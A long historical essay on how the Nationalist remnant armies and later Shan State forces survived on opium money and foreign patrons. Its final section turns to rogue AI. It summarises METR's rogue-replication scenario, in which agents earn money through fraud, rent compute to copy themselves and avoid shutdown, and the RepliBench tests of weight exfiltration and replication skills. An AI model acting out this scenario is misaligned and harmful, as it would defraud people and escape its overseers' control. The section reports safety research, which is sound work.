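Tuan and Li could send their men to fight at Ban Khwan because they had a safe base. Opium paid for much of what the two armies used in the 1960s, but the money could not buy them land that the Burmese and Chinese armies would leave alone. They also needed buyers for tonnes of an illegal drug, a road to the market and a source of modern weapons. They depended on Thailand for most of this and on Laos for some of it.

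### Two mountains in Thailand

The Fifth Army settled at Mae Salong, a mountain about thirty miles north-west of the town of Chiang Rai, and the Third Army at Tam Ngop, about fifty miles to the west. Both camps stood in jungle a few miles from the Burmese border, and McCoy writes that the Thai government knew about them and consented. *From Poppies to Tea Gardens* (Hung, 2026) dates the crossing to 1964, three years after Tuan arrived. The later date may refer to a more formal arrangement with the Thai military.

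Thailand had wanted such a force on its border for years. When the Thai government realised in March 1954 that Taiwan meant to withdraw all the troops from Burma, it objected, on the pretext that Burmese and Karen forces were fighting near the frontier. Cui also cites a Taiwanese foreign ministry file of October 1961, according to which Thailand asked for Nationalist troops to return to the north to fight Communists in Laos and Burma. This is hard to reconcile with General Dawee's plan in April 1961 to disarm Tuan's men by force. The government may have changed its mind over the summer, or Dawee may have been telling the other members of the evacuation mission what they wanted to hear.

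The soldiers were useful to Bangkok because it hardly governed the land behind its northern border. They also collected intelligence about the frontier through their radio posts. A Thai observer whom Cui quotes thought replacing them would take at least two divisions of regular troops. In 1966 Tuan said, "If we were not here, the Communists would be," and some Western diplomats privately agreed.

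In return, the generals got a place to live, and the Thai government kept quiet about them. It continued to call their men civilian refugees, and a United Nations team that spent two months studying Thailand's drug problem early in 1967 found no substantial evidence of them. The pretence also protected Thai officials. General Phao had made the government notorious for opium dealing in the 1950s, and senior officers still shared in the profits, according to a 1971 *New York Times* report that Cui cites.

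The armies also needed Thailand to get their opium to market. Chiang Mai had the country's northernmost railway station, and brokers came up from Bangkok to buy there. The drugs then went from Bangkok to Hong Kong by trawler or commercial aircraft. The price of opium nearly doubled between Chiang Mai and Bangkok, so a large part of the profit came from a stretch of the route that the armies could not protect with mule drivers and mortars.

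### The 1967 Opium War

In February 1967 a young Shan warlord called Khun Sa told the two armies that their caravans would have to pay him a tax in the Wa States, the same tax his caravans paid them on entering Thailand or Laos. Operators at the armies' radio posts were already reporting that his brokers were buying more opium than anyone had before.

Khun Sa's customer was General Ouane Rattikone, the commander of the Lao army, who also owned opium refineries along the Mekong. Ouane had recently gained control of enough transport planes and helicopters to expand his business, and McCoy writes that he then placed a particularly large order with Khun Sa.

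The caravan that set out in June carried 16 tons of raw opium, worth $500,000 wholesale in Chiang Mai. McCoy estimates that Khun Sa's share would have bought at least 1,000 carbines and let him expand his army from 2,000 men to 3,000, nearly as many as Tuan and Li had combined. That prospect probably worried the two generals more than the lost duty, about $72,000 at the Thai border rate. Ma Ching-kuo persuaded them to settle their differences, and they merged their best units into a force of 1,000 men.

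Khun Sa's men had 200 miles to cover in the monsoon. Smaller caravans joined them on the way, and by the time they reached Kengtung, 500 men and 300 mules were walking in a single file more than a mile long. The radio posts tracked them throughout. The Nationalists ambushed the column east of Kengtung, but its rearguard counter-attacked and the column escaped with the opium. The caravan crossed the Mekong into Laos on 14 and 15 July. Two days later it reached Ban Khwan, a village of twenty families where Ouane had a sawmill and a refinery.

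The Shan soldiers warned the villagers that there would probably be a fight. The head of the primary school hurried downriver to alert the nearest Lao army post, and over the next ten days the families moved their belongings across the river to Thailand. The Shans took up position at the sawmill, which stood on a sandbank running a hundred feet out into the Mekong. They parked their mules on the bank, collected boats from nearby towns and built a barricade of logs. A lumberyard deep in mud lay in front of the barricade.

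The Nationalists arrived on 26 July. Ouane sent an officer by helicopter to order both sides out of Laos. The Nationalists demanded $250,000, half the value of the opium, to leave, and Khun Sa radioed from Burma to tell his men to stay where they were. Several hundred more soldiers came from Mae Salong, and on 29 July the Nationalists attacked the barricade. Both sides had heavy machine guns, mortars and recoilless rifles, and people could hear the battle miles away.

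At noon the next day six Lao air force planes flew up the river and dropped 500-pound bombs on both the Shans and the Nationalists. The squadron flew four or five missions a day for two days. Ouane, who had the prime minister's consent, put a paratroop battalion south of the village and sent two infantry battalions down the trail from the north. The 400 surviving Shans escaped to Burma in their boats, leaving behind 82 dead and most of the opium. The Nationalists had no boats and did not want to abandon their heavy weapons. They got six miles up the bank before the Lao infantry cut them off.

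After two weeks of talks they paid Ouane $7,500 to let them go home. Thai police reported that some 700 men crossed the river on 19 August, leaving behind 70 dead and 24 machine guns. By McCoy's figure, the generals had sent several hundred more men, so some may have returned separately, or the figure may be too high. The police made a show of disarming them, but the soldiers then rode back to Mae Salong in eighteen hired buses with 300 carbines, 70 machine guns and two recoilless rifles.

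Ouane's paratroopers collected the opium. The fighting had burned down his refinery at Ban Khwan, but he reportedly had five others nearby. He was a trafficker too, like the men he bombed, but he could call on an air force and three battalions, and could claim to be defending his country's territory. The opium trade had paid for Khun Sa's and the Nationalists' armies, which could fight each other on roughly equal terms, but neither could counter a government with aircraft.

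The Third and Fifth Armies nevertheless came out of the war well. Ouane took from them the right to tax Burmese opium entering Laos, but Shan caravans kept paying them taxes at the Thai border. Khun Sa had lost his cargo and much of his prestige, and by the end of 1968 more than half his soldiers had deserted. In 1972 McCoy called the war the last challenge to the armies' hold on the Shan opium trade, but Khun Sa's later career proved him wrong.

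The retreat depended on Thailand letting the men back in. If it had closed the border that August, they would have had to face either Ouane's battalions or the Burmese army. The battle had embarrassed the Thai government, which announced that the Nationalists were invading and sent several thousand troops to Chiang Mai. According to McCoy, the government also put the Nationalists' camps under the supervision of the Royal Thai Army and required their generals to report every movement in and out to Bangkok. But the government did nothing to reduce their strength.

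### Where the weapons came from

Some of the guns on those buses may have been fifteen years old. According to Cui, the United States gave Li Mi's troops 2,000 carbines, 1,000 rifles and 200 machine guns at the start of the Korean War. The carbines and rifles would have been almost enough to arm each of the 3,200 men Tuan and Li commanded in the 1960s, although some of the weapons must have worn out or gone to other units. Taiwan had added to the stock, and Burmese troops captured five tons of American ammunition at Mong Pa Liao in 1961.

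The armies needed new ammunition for their old rifles and had no factory to make it. Lao soldiers, the rebels' main source of arms, had weapons to spare. McCoy explains why in his account of the Shan National Army, a rebel group that dealt with Ouane. The CIA was sending large arms shipments to the right-wing general Phoumi Nosavan, whose officers listed nonexistent soldiers to collect their pay, so there were more guns than men. Ouane, who ran Phoumi's opium business, could trade the surplus for Burmese opium.

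No one has documented the same exchange between Ouane and Tuan or Li. But some of the Nationalists had served under Phoumi until 1962, and Tuan and Li both dealt in arms. *Kuomintang (KMT)* (1973), a British report from Chiang Mai, called them "independent warlords trading in opium and arms". Opium money could therefore buy weapons, largely because the United States had sent neighbouring governments more weapons than they used or guarded.

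### Fighting for Thailand

The Communist Party of Thailand began attacking government forces in the north in August 1965, and many of its fighters there were Hmong. McCoy traces the wider Hmong revolt to police extortion. In May 1967 Thai officials came three times to one village in Chiang Rai province to collect payment for letting farmers clear opium fields. The villagers paid the first two times but attacked the provincial police who came the third time. Sixty policemen returned the next day and burned the village. A clumsy army campaign that October provoked a major uprising, and the revolt spread when the army bombed villages with napalm. Guerrillas killed the governor of Chiang Rai, in September 1969 according to Cui.

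At the end of that year the defence minister, Thanom Kittikachorn, offered Tuan and Li supplies if they would fight the guerrillas. They accepted after long consideration. That December Tuan sent 500 men into the mountains near the Mekong and Li sent 900 to a neighbouring range. Together these were more than two-fifths of the troops McCoy says they had. The Nationalists understood small-unit fighting and could speak to the hill peoples, while the Thai army was bad at mountain warfare. Tuan recruited Akha, Lisu and Lahu men in the west of the province and sent them to fight Hmong in the east.

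Thailand supported the Nationalist troops far better than it had in the 1960s. By mid-1971, two Thai air force helicopters were flying between the Nationalist camps and Thai bases, a photographic laboratory was working around the clock on pictures of the mountains, and a Thai general had taken command. The United States helped pay for the support. CIA advisers reportedly fought alongside the troops and complained that it was hard to relay requests for artillery fire between the two armies' radio networks.

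The Nationalists' own report, which Cui found in a private collection, describes six large campaigns between December 1970 and the end of 1975. Zhao Xueyuan, a Fifth Army veteran, remembered guerrillas working in groups of about ten, laying mines and cutting off water supplies. The soldiers also helped build and guard roads into the hills until 1979. From 1971, the government settled them in thirteen villages along the border.

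Land seems to have been a strong incentive. *Review of narcotics problem in Hong Kong* (1973), the British file containing the Chiang Mai report, notes that the soldiers cleared one area "most efficiently" when Thailand promised they could live there. Afterwards they did little aggressive patrolling, although they dealt harshly with anyone who entered the area.

The Kuomintang soldiers' last big battle took place from January to April 1981 in Phetchabun, well outside their own border districts. About 400 of them captured Communist bases at Khao Ya and Khao Kho, and a Thai major-general sent a letter of commendation. Cui argues that the soldiers were vital to bringing the border under state control, though he acknowledges that many Communist guerrillas escaped into Laos and came back to attack again. He relies heavily on veterans and on documents they kept, but the letter supports their account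 of 1981, since the Thai army had no need to flatter foreign soldiers.

The men did not consider themselves part of the Thai army. Mo Xianghai, who broke a leg fighting in 1980, told Cui that his pension was much lower than a Thai soldier's. "We are not Thai soldiers but Chinese who want to survive in Thailand," he said.

### Paying the generals to stop

In the second half of 1970 General Kriangsak Chamanan, the deputy chief of staff of Thailand's supreme command, negotiated terms for the soldiers' future. The US State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* (1971) lists the terms. The soldiers were to clear the Communists from certain areas, hand in their weapons to government storehouses and leave the opium trade. Thailand would give them tea seedlings, farm equipment and livestock, and let them settle. Tuan and Li asked to sell the 1971 crop first because they would need the money while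 they re-established themselves, and Kriangsak evidently let them.

American diplomats had orders to act against heroin, and they pressed him to go faster. In August 1971 they gave him details of the generals' recent opium shipments. He did not dispute them, and asked for help finding the refineries. He admitted he could not be sure the generals would keep their word. When the Americans proposed sending the soldiers into Burma to destroy other traffickers' opium, he said a few Thais would have to go with them to guard against a double-cross.

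The CIA was "highly skeptical" that the soldiers would give up such a lucrative business. Nelson (1971) pointed out in *Memorandum From the Chief of the Far East Division* that the generals had already obtained a one-year delay and could find a reason to ask for another.

According to the US State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Thailand* (1971), Kriangsak met both generals on 27 October, and they told him how much opium they had in stock. He offered to buy it all at the market price in a single purchase. They accepted and promised to leave the trade. He needed American money for this because he was already feeding and housing soldiers' families in five or six places near the border and was running short of money.

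The Americans provided 20.8 million baht, about $1 million, and Thailand added 17 million baht for resettlement. On 7 March 1972 Thai officials burned 26 tons of opium in Chiang Mai. The American money came to about $38 per kilogram, a little more than the wholesale value per kilogram of Khun Sa's cargo five years earlier, so the generals gave up very little by selling to the government. The generals had also brought a twenty-seventh ton, but the officials had no money for it and sent it back with them.

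Critics soon alleged that only five of the 26 tons were opium. American narcotics officials, who had taken samples from all 319 bags, denied this. But an informer had told one of the officials that the bags were 30 per cent fodder.

The CIA was right to doubt a quick end to the trade. In April 1972, a month after the fire, NBC News reported a heroin laboratory at Tam Ngop, and in 1971 the CIA had named one at Mae Salong among the most important in the region. Many officers and men refused the settlement terms, and Tuan and Li said they no longer controlled those who did. But the agreement had some effect. By 1973 the generals were putting part of the money into tea plantations, with Kriangsak's help. Ordinary soldiers had never made the large profits, so they probably gave up little by growing tea instead of leading mules through Burma under fire.

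### From soldiers to tea farmers

The soldiers kept most of their weapons for another decade. In 1984 the Thai government adopted an assimilation policy that required them to hand in their arms, disband their units and close their Chinese-language schools in return for citizenship and free plots of land. The Los Angeles Times' *The Remaining Veterans of China's 'Lost Army' Cling to Old Life Styles* says that a few years later, between 13,000 and 20,000 Nationalists and family members lived in the thirteen villages, but only about 2,900 people had become citizens. It also says that Thailand let two villages keep their guns as a defence against Khun Sa, and that officials said other people were hiding theirs.

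The army probably disbanded as much because of age as because of policy. By then many of the veterans were in their late sixties and seventies, Tuan had died in 1981, and Li was nearly blind. The World of Chinese adds that the soldiers' sons had little interest in soldiering. American drug officials thought the Nationalists were less active in narcotics than before but still had a lot invested in heroin, and Li's group still controlled parts of the smuggling frontier.

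Tea replaced some of the lost income. Hung explains that writers and journalists in Taiwan rediscovered the "lost army" in the early 1980s, and that the sympathy they aroused brought aid, including oolong plants, machinery and instructors. Tea did best in Chiang Rai, where the Fifth Army's veterans lived. Tea also helped the Thai state govern the hills, because officials measured and recorded the terraces, and factories needed roads, water and electricity. But Taiwan came to prefer tea from Vietnam, so growers had to look for buyers elsewhere.

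Mae Salong now sells its tea, Yunnanese food and history to tourists. Tam Ngop has done less well. In the Nepali Times' *Tham Ngop*, a resident said that the young people had left for Chiang Mai or Bangkok because there were no jobs, and that the old people lived on wild greens and berries. She knew little about the soldiers except that they had come from Yunnan and fought the Communists.

### Landlord or second metropole

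The strongest evidence that Thailand became a second metropole comes from the years after 1969. Thailand gave the soldiers supplies, air transport and artillery support, decided whom they would fight, and placed them under a general. It paid pensions to some of the wounded and eventually gave many of the others citizenship. Taiwan had done little more for the army in 1952, and had never been able to give it somewhere to live.

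But the armies had survived for most of the 1960s without any known Thai subsidy. Tuan and Li appointed their own officers, found their own recruits and earned their money from the opium trade, which Thailand had banned. They watched the border in exchange for the land. Even after 1969, Thailand lacked the control that a metropole would have over its own troops. It could not easily evict the armies or order them to stop trading opium, so it had to bargain. Kriangsak waited for them to sell one harvest and then paid them for the next stock.

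"Landlord" is therefore the better word for Thailand's role in the 1960s. After 1969 Thailand was also an employer. It came close to being a metropole during the campaigns, but it never fully commanded the generals or replaced their opium income. Still, the army could do without Taiwan, its old metropole, more easily than it could do without Thailand. Tuan kept nearly all his men when Taiwan stopped paying in 1961. If Thailand had expelled him, opium would have been of little use, because Burma and China had driven his army out and Laos had bombed it.

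Thailand's need for soldiers in the hills protected the generals from eviction. By the early 1980s the Communists had lost their bases and the Thai government had roads into the border districts. The government ordered the soldiers to disarm three years after their last battle.

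## The opium armies that followed

Khun Sa received basic military training from the Nationalists in the early 1950s. By the late 1970s he was the leading opium trafficker in the region, ahead of the remnant army's Third and Fifth Armies, which Thailand ordered to disarm in 1984. Two other large armies in Shan State, those of the Burmese Communists and the Wa, also drew part of their income from drugs. If these armies survived without a foreign patron, the remnant army's survival probably depended on more than luck and connections.

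### What the remnant army left behind

The remnant army had opened a reliable route for Shan opium to Thailand, which later traffickers also used. The remnant army also changed Burma's army. The political scientist Mary Callahan argues in her 2003 book *Making Enemies* that failures such as the defeat of 1953 pushed Burmese officers to turn a loose collection of units into a centralised standing army. That army ran the country from 1958 to 1960 and seized power in 1962. Robert Taylor, another political scientist, had argued in the 1970s that the Nationalist intervention strengthened the army's position in Burmese politics. Burma's army would probably have grown anyway, because it was also fighting Communist and Karen rebels, but only the Nationalists gave China a reason to invade.

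According to Buchanan, Burmese army commanders who came to the Shan hills to fight the Nationalists and local rebels gradually took over much of the work of the princes' officials. The princes announced in 1952 that they would withdraw from administration, and they formally handed over their powers in 1959. By then Burmese soldiers were abusing villagers during operations, and neither the princes nor the state government could stop them.

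On 22 November 1959 Bo Mawng, a former policeman, and Kyaw Toon, a former student activist, captured the government-held town of Tangyan with about 300 men. The Burmese army bombed them out, but as the news spread, more than three dozen small rebel bands sprang up across Shan State. Jimmy Yang, who led one of the later armed groups, thought there were over 100 by the early 1970s. Adrian Cowell told the United States Congress in 1975 that no Burmese official dared enter the interior without an escort of 250 to 500 soldiers.

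Some of these bands worked for the government. From 1963 it let local militias trade opium and use its roads if they fought the rebels, which saved it from paying them. Khun Sa commanded one of these militias, so he was nominally an ally of the Burmese army when he sent out his 1967 caravan.

The drug trade later also brought foreign equipment to the Burmese army, the main enemy of the armies that the opium trade funded. David Scott Mathieson, an independent analyst, writes in The Irrawaddy's *Book Review* that the United States gave Burma an $80 million package between 1974 and 1988 to suppress narcotics, including 28 helicopters. The Transnational Institute's *Bouncing Back* adds that the army used the helicopters mainly against ethnic rebels. From 1985 Burmese crews also sprayed poppy fields with an American weedkiller, but the estimated harvest rose from 350 metric tons that year to 1,280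 in 1988.

### Why opium money was not enough

Buchanan compares Shan State with Kachin State, northern Thailand and northern Laos to find out why independent strongmen flourished only in Shan State, which had dozens of them. Kachin State, in Burma's far north, also had opium and a long war, but it produced one highly centralised rebel force, the Kachin Independence Army. In northern Thailand and northern Laos, the big traffickers were generals and other officials, such as Phao and Ouane, who owed their position to the state.

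He concludes that strongmen could emerge only after some upheaval had destroyed the arrangements by which villagers lived and the authority of their old rulers, and only with an income that no official could cut off. Even then, a strongman had to persuade people to obey him. If he relied too much on force, villagers would flee, hide their rice and opium, or turn against him, and if he relied only on gifts, they might ignore his orders. Successful strongmen protected villagers and followed local ideas of how a powerful man should behave.

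Differences among the strongmen support this argument. Some with similar access to opium gained very different amounts of influence, and some groups with little money had more influence than richer rivals. Buchanan draws a parallel with Francisco Thoumi's work on the Andean cocaine trade. Until the late 1990s, Colombia had a smaller share of the illegal drug sector than Peru or Bolivia but suffered far more drug violence than either.

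But all four of Buchanan's regions grew opium, so his comparison cannot show whether strongmen would have emerged without it. Villagers' acceptance of a leader is also hard to measure except by whether he lasted. The remnant army fits the argument badly, since it burned villages, gave their inhabitants very little and still survived for decades. It may not have needed villagers' consent after 1961 because Thailand gave it somewhere else to live.

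### Three later armies

The table compares the three later armies on the five things that a metropole supplies. The troop figures are outside estimates.

| | Communist Party of Burma | Khun Sa's armies | United Wa State Army |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 1968–89 on the Chinese border | 1960s to 1996 | 1989 to the present |
| Soldiers | 10,000–15,000 in the 1980s | about 20,000 at their peak | 20,000–30,000 |
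| Money | Chinese aid, then taxes on trade and opium | over $200 million a year from opium and heroin | drugs, tin, jade and casinos; total unknown |
| Weapons | China | black markets in Laos and Thailand | largely China |
| People | Wa, Kokang Chinese and other hill peoples | mostly Shan recruits | Wa recruits and conscripts |
| Refuge and cover | Chinese border | Thailand to 1982, then the Burmese side of the border | ceasefire territory next to China |
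| Orders and purpose | Communist revolution | Khun Sa's command; Shan independence | Wa self-government |
| Outcome | mutiny and break-up | surrender | still governs its territory |

### The Communist Party of Burma

The Communist Party of Burma had been fighting the government since 1948, but China built the party's army in Shan State. On 1 January 1968 a force that China had trained and armed crossed the border from Yunnan. Over the next decade China provided weapons, ammunition, food, advisers, volunteers and a radio station on Chinese soil, which was more support than any foreign government had ever given the remnant army.

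China cut most of this aid from the late 1970s, when Deng Xiaoping's government wanted better relations with Rangoon. The party then relied on taxing goods that crossed the Chinese border and opium grown in its territory. Bertil Lintner, who travelled through the area in 1986 and 1987, found that the party's army still had plenty of Chinese weapons but its soldiers had little interest in Communism. Most of the leaders were ageing Burmans from the lowlands, while most soldiers came from the hills. In the mid-1980s the leadership tried to stop officers from trading drugs for their own profit, which annoyed the commanders it relied on.

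In March 1989 the party's troops in Kokang mutinied under a local commander, Peng Jiasheng. In April Wa soldiers captured the party's headquarters at Panghsang, and the leaders fled to China. The army split into four regional forces, the largest of which was the Wa.

The party had kept its army in the field for about ten years after losing most of its aid, so local taxes and old weapons were evidently enough to support a large force. But the commanders who collected the taxes no longer needed the party, much as Tuan and Li no longer needed Taiwan. Opium was only part of the reason for the break-up. The soldiers also resented having Burman leaders and fighting battles with heavy losses for them, and taxes on ordinary trade would have given local commanders some independence even without drugs.

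### Khun Sa

Khun Sa never had a home government behind him, but he made deals with several states. The Burmese army arrested him in 1969 after discovering that he was talking to Shan rebels. His followers kidnapped two Soviet doctors in 1973 to bargain for his freedom, and he left prison the following year. General Kriangsak, who had bought the Nationalists' opium in 1972, reportedly brokered the release.

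In 1976 Khun Sa regrouped his men at Ban Hin Taek, a village on the Thai side of the border. Thailand tolerated both him and the Nationalists as buffers against Communist rebels. But under American pressure it turned against him, and in January 1982 about 1,000 Thai soldiers with helicopter gunships drove him out in a four-day battle. Within a year he had rebuilt his army in Burma and taken another stretch of the frontier.

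Khun Sa's recovery weakens the claim that Tuan's army could not have survived expulsion from Thailand, because it shows that a rich trafficker who lost one host could find another. But Khun Sa was a native of Shan State who had once served the Burmese government, and Burmese officers again left him alone because he fought their other enemies. Tuan led foreign soldiers whom both Burma and China had already attacked, so he had little reason to expect the same treatment.

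In 1985 Khun Sa merged his force with another rebel group to form the Mong Tai Army. By the early 1990s, according to Buchanan, he had roughly 20,000 soldiers, governed more than 10,000 people in his base area and took in over $200 million a year. That is about $10,000 per soldier, compared with the $1,100 per man that five caravans might have earned Tuan and Li at 1974 prices. The comparison overstates his advantage, because the $10,000 is revenue before costs and American consumer prices had nearly tripled in between. But he also had a better business, because international syndicates paid him to guard their heroin refineries, while Tuan and Li had earned much of their money by carrying raw opium.

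Despite this income, his army collapsed quickly. In 1994 American and Thai agents began Operation Tiger Trap, a campaign against his network of brokers, and his revenue fell as they arrested his contacts. The Wa army was also attacking him. Some of his officers broke away in 1995, complaining that he used Shan independence as a front for selling drugs.

Khun Sa was in poor health when he surrendered to the Burmese government in January 1996. In return, Buchanan writes, he received an amnesty, a secure house in Rangoon, medical care and business concessions. The government also refused to extradite him to the United States, where he faced drug charges. Some of his soldiers refused to surrender and kept fighting for an independent Shan State, though without most of his money.

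### The United Wa State Army

The Wa soldiers who mutinied in 1989 soon made peace with the Burmese government. Lo Hsing Han, a major drug trafficker, helped arrange the ceasefire, according to The Irrawaddy. The Wa soldiers kept their weapons and territory, and the government encouraged them to go into business. But it also restricted the legal trade open to ceasefire groups, and the Transnational Institute argues that this left them partly dependent on illegal income.

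China then pressed the Wa leaders to stop growing opium. They banned the crop in 2005, as leaders in neighbouring Kokang and Mong La had already done. The Transnational Institute found that all three groups strictly enforced their bans. In January 2005 the United States indicted eight Wa leaders on charges of trafficking heroin and methamphetamine, a synthetic stimulant. Critics said that the Wa army had switched from opium to methamphetamine.

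The ban shows that an army that had depended on opium as it grew could stop farmers from growing it and still keep its territory, because it had other income. Mathieson thinks the Wa are now mainly investors in methamphetamine laboratories run by Chinese syndicates, and also earn money from tin, jade and casinos. He disputes the common description of the Wa army as the region's dominant drug producer. E-International Relations' *Myanmar's Shan Civilians* (2024) repeats the claim that the army may be the largest trafficking organisation in the world, but there are no reliable accounts of its income.

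Drugs alone do not explain the Wa army's success. Mathieson gives most of the credit to the Wa themselves, the Burmese army, which granted them autonomy in 1989, and China, which provided military and economic support. E-International Relations lists anti-aircraft systems, armoured vehicles and helicopters among the Chinese weapons, although China has denied supplying the helicopters. People in Wa territory use Chinese money and speak Mandarin as a common language. China does not openly command the Wa army, but it supplies at least weapons and diplomatic cover, two of the things the remnant army most needed from its sponsors.

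The Wa army was still in a strong position in 2026. On 3 and 4 August its leaders held talks with the military government of Myanmar (called Burma until 1989) about drugs, online fraud and regional autonomy. They also met the military ruler, Min Aung Hlaing. The Wa delegates promised to act against fraud centres in their territory along the Chinese border. Burma News International's *Myanmar Junta, Wa Armed Group Hold Talks on Regional Autonomy* calls the Wa army the largest ethnic armed organisation in the country and says it has long demanded a full state of its own within Myanmar.

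Less than two weeks later, the Wa army closed more than 20 Christian churches. Its spokesman said that a radical sect from abroad had been spreading false teachings, and that the churches could reopen once the authorities had dealt with the sect. According to MGR Online's Thai report *Wa Army Orders More Than 20 Churches Closed* (2026), the order also covered the army's southern region on the Thai border. That region includes most of Mong Hsat district, where the remnant army once had its headquarters.

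Of the three later armies, the Wa army has lasted best and has the strongest patron, China. Chinese support may partly result from the army's strength, since China has good reason to cultivate whoever controls its border. But the Wa army has never gone long without a patron, so it is not an example of drugs replacing one.

### Whether drug money ruins an army

The Transnational Institute writes that some armed groups in Shan State became more committed to the opium trade than to their original political aims. Research on rebel finance has examined whether this is a general pattern. Much of that research concerns "lootable" resources such as opium, coca and diamonds, which are easy to smuggle because they are worth a lot for their weight.

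In the early 2000s the economists Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler compared many countries statistically and argued that opportunities to make money explained the outbreak of civil wars better than political grievances did. James Fearon, a political scientist, found that wars tended to last longer where rebels could sell contraband. But these studies mostly used national figures, and critics whom Buchanan cites point out that these describe the state better than they describe the rebels. Some attempts to repeat the results with other measures found a weak link between resources and war, or none.

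Unlike diamond deposits, opium production can itself be a result of war, because farmers decide each year whether to plant poppies. Buchanan argues that the opium boom in Shan State was partly a response to abuses by the Burmese army. When a study finds opium and rebellion in the same place, the rebellion may therefore have led to the opium, or the government's violence may have led to both.

Jeremy Weinstein tested the effect on discipline more directly in his 2007 book *Inside Rebellion*. He compared rebel groups in Uganda, Mozambique and Peru, using data on violence and interviews with nearly 200 former fighters and civilians. He argued that rich groups attract recruits who want quick rewards, while poor groups have to rely on people who believe in the cause and are willing to wait for them. The richer groups treated civilians worse. In Peru, the branch of the Shining Path guerrillas that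 taxed the coca trade was less disciplined than the poorer branch in the highlands.

Weinstein's argument applies to money from foreign governments as well as to money from drugs. Renamo, his example in Mozambique, had Rhodesian and then South African support. The remnant army fits this well, because it was forcing villagers to grow opium and executing headmen while Taiwan and the United States were still arming it. An army that loses its patron and turns to drugs may not become much more abusive if the patron's money had already made it abusive.

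Paul Staniland, who studied rebel groups in South Asia, argued in a 2012 article that a group with strong social ties can use money to become more disciplined, while a group with weak ties is likely to fall apart over it. This seems to explain Shan State better than the idea he disputed, that wealth by itself corrupts rebel groups. The Wa army, whose leaders and soldiers came from the same people, stayed together and could enforce an unpopular opium ban. The Communist Party, whose leaders had few ties with their troops, could not stop its own officers from trading.

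It is harder to judge whether an army has lost its purpose. Buchanan objects to dividing rebels into those who seek justice and those who seek profit, since any army has to feed and arm its men, and in some war zones drugs are the only product worth selling. The Chinese Communists and the Viet Minh both took money from opium in their early years while still seeking power, so a general's trade in opium does not prove that he has given up his cause. The small number of raids Tuan made on China in the 1960s is better evidence of his priorities than the size of his caravans.

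### The drug economy today

Myanmar's farmers planted 53,100 hectares of poppies in 2025, 17 per cent more than the year before and the most in ten years, according to *Myanmar’s opium cultivation reaches ten-year peak* (2025), a statement by the United Nations drugs office (UNODC). The harvest rose by only 1 per cent, to 1,010 tonnes, because fighting had reduced yields. UNODC's survey put the price of fresh opium at about $329 a kilogram, more than double the 2019 price, according to India Today NE's *After Taliban halts opium in Afghanistan, Myanmar emerges as world’s top producer*. The survey valued the whole opium economy, including heroin, at between $641 million and $1.05 billion.

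Most of the opium still comes from the hills where the remnant army once collected its tax. Shan State produced 88 per cent of the country's opium in 2024, according to India Today NE's *Myanmar remains world’s leading source of opium and heroin*. The farmers remain poor. The United Nations blames much of the recent growth on the civil war that followed the 2021 military coup.

Myanmar became the largest known producer of opium because the Taliban banned it in Afghanistan in 2022, but may already have lost that position. Hürriyet Daily News' *Afghanistan opium poppy cultivation surges despite gov’t ban* (2026) reports that Afghan production rose from 300 tonnes in 2025 to 1,500 in 2026. Myanmar's harvest would have to grow by almost half to match that, and the United Nations has not yet published its 2026 figures.

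Methamphetamine may now matter more to Shan State's armed groups than opium. Myanmar is the world's largest producer of methamphetamine, which is cheaper to make than opium and easier to produce on an industrial scale. It is so plentiful that some employers pay wages in it. Sai Kungdala, a refugee from Shan State, told E-International Relations that his employer had paid him half in cash and half in methamphetamine pills. By 2024 employers were paying workers entirely in pills, which sold for only 200 kyat each because everyone already had some.

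The remnant army's opium trade depended on thousands of hill farmers and a good harvest. A methamphetamine laboratory instead needs chemicals from abroad, skilled workers and protection. Both rebel armies and government-backed militias can provide that protection. The Transnational Institute found that the militias were also heavily involved in the drug trade, and that some of their leaders won seats in Myanmar's parliaments in 2010.

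## Whether rogue AI could live on illicit income

Some AI researchers worry that a rogue AI could one day support itself through crime, much as the armies of Shan State did. A rogue AI is a system that runs outside the control of its developer or any authorised operator. It would need compute, meaning processors and time on them. To get it, the system would have to rent compute with money it had earned or stolen, or break into other people's machines.

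### The rogue replication scenario

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, published an early full account of this possibility in November 2024 and called it rogue replication. By METR's definition, the danger begins once AI systems can get and keep the resources they need to operate independently of humans, and can avoid being shut down.

In this scenario, a rogue agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself with software tools) makes some money and rents more compute to run another copy of itself, which then does the same. The population grows as long as the average copy earns more than its compute costs and new copies appear faster than people can find and stop the old ones.

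METR found no decisive barrier to agents multiplying like this on a large scale. It estimated that agents with a 5 per cent share of one type of email fraud would take in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. This implies that the fraud brings in at least $4 billion a year in total, since 5 per cent of that is $200 million.

The number of copies the money could support depends on the price of compute. Qwen3.5-122B, a Chinese model that anyone can download, needed two H100 processors in one of the experiments described below. Assuming each processor rents for $2 an hour, though prices vary, a copy would have to earn $96 a day to cover its rent. At that rate, $200 million would keep about 5,700 copies running for a year. But agents would have to take their share of the fraud from human criminals, and banks would probably tighten their checks if losses rose.

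METR gave rogue replication a lower priority than other risks at the time. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI companies have also downgraded it in their safety rules. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, at first treated autonomous replication as an ability that would trigger stricter safeguards. It reduced this to a checkpoint in 2024 and dropped replication from the thresholds for those safeguards in 2026. OpenAI moved replication from the abilities it tracks to those it only researches, so a model's ability to replicate no longer affects whether the company can release it.

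By late 2025, however, METR was focusing on two threats, rogue replication and AI systems that make AI research more than ten times faster. That autumn it assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which had about an even chance of completing a software task that takes a skilled person 2 hours 42 minutes. On an aggressive projection, METR expected OpenAI's models to manage tasks of about 13 and a half hours by April 2026, which it still considered too little for rogue replication. Agents would have to be much more reliable at much more complex work to hide from the police and fraud investigators.

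METR also pointed out that agents do worse in messy real situations than in tests. Models that could solve hour-long programming problems had made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. OpenAI reviewed and approved METR's assessment before publication. The forecast covered only six months and ended in the spring of 2026.

### Tests of replication

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) separately tests the skills an AI would need to replicate itself. Its benchmark, *RepliBench* (Black et al., 2025), has 86 tasks in 20 families, which cover obtaining resources, getting a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) out of a protected system, setting up a copy on new compute, and keeping that copy running for a long time.

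Black and colleagues tested five leading models on the tasks and concluded that none yet posed a credible threat of self-replication. The models could rent servers from cloud companies and write programs that spread by themselves. They had trouble passing the identity checks that financial firms and other companies run on new customers, and setting up copies that would keep working. Still, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of success in 15 of the 20 task families when given ten tries at each task.

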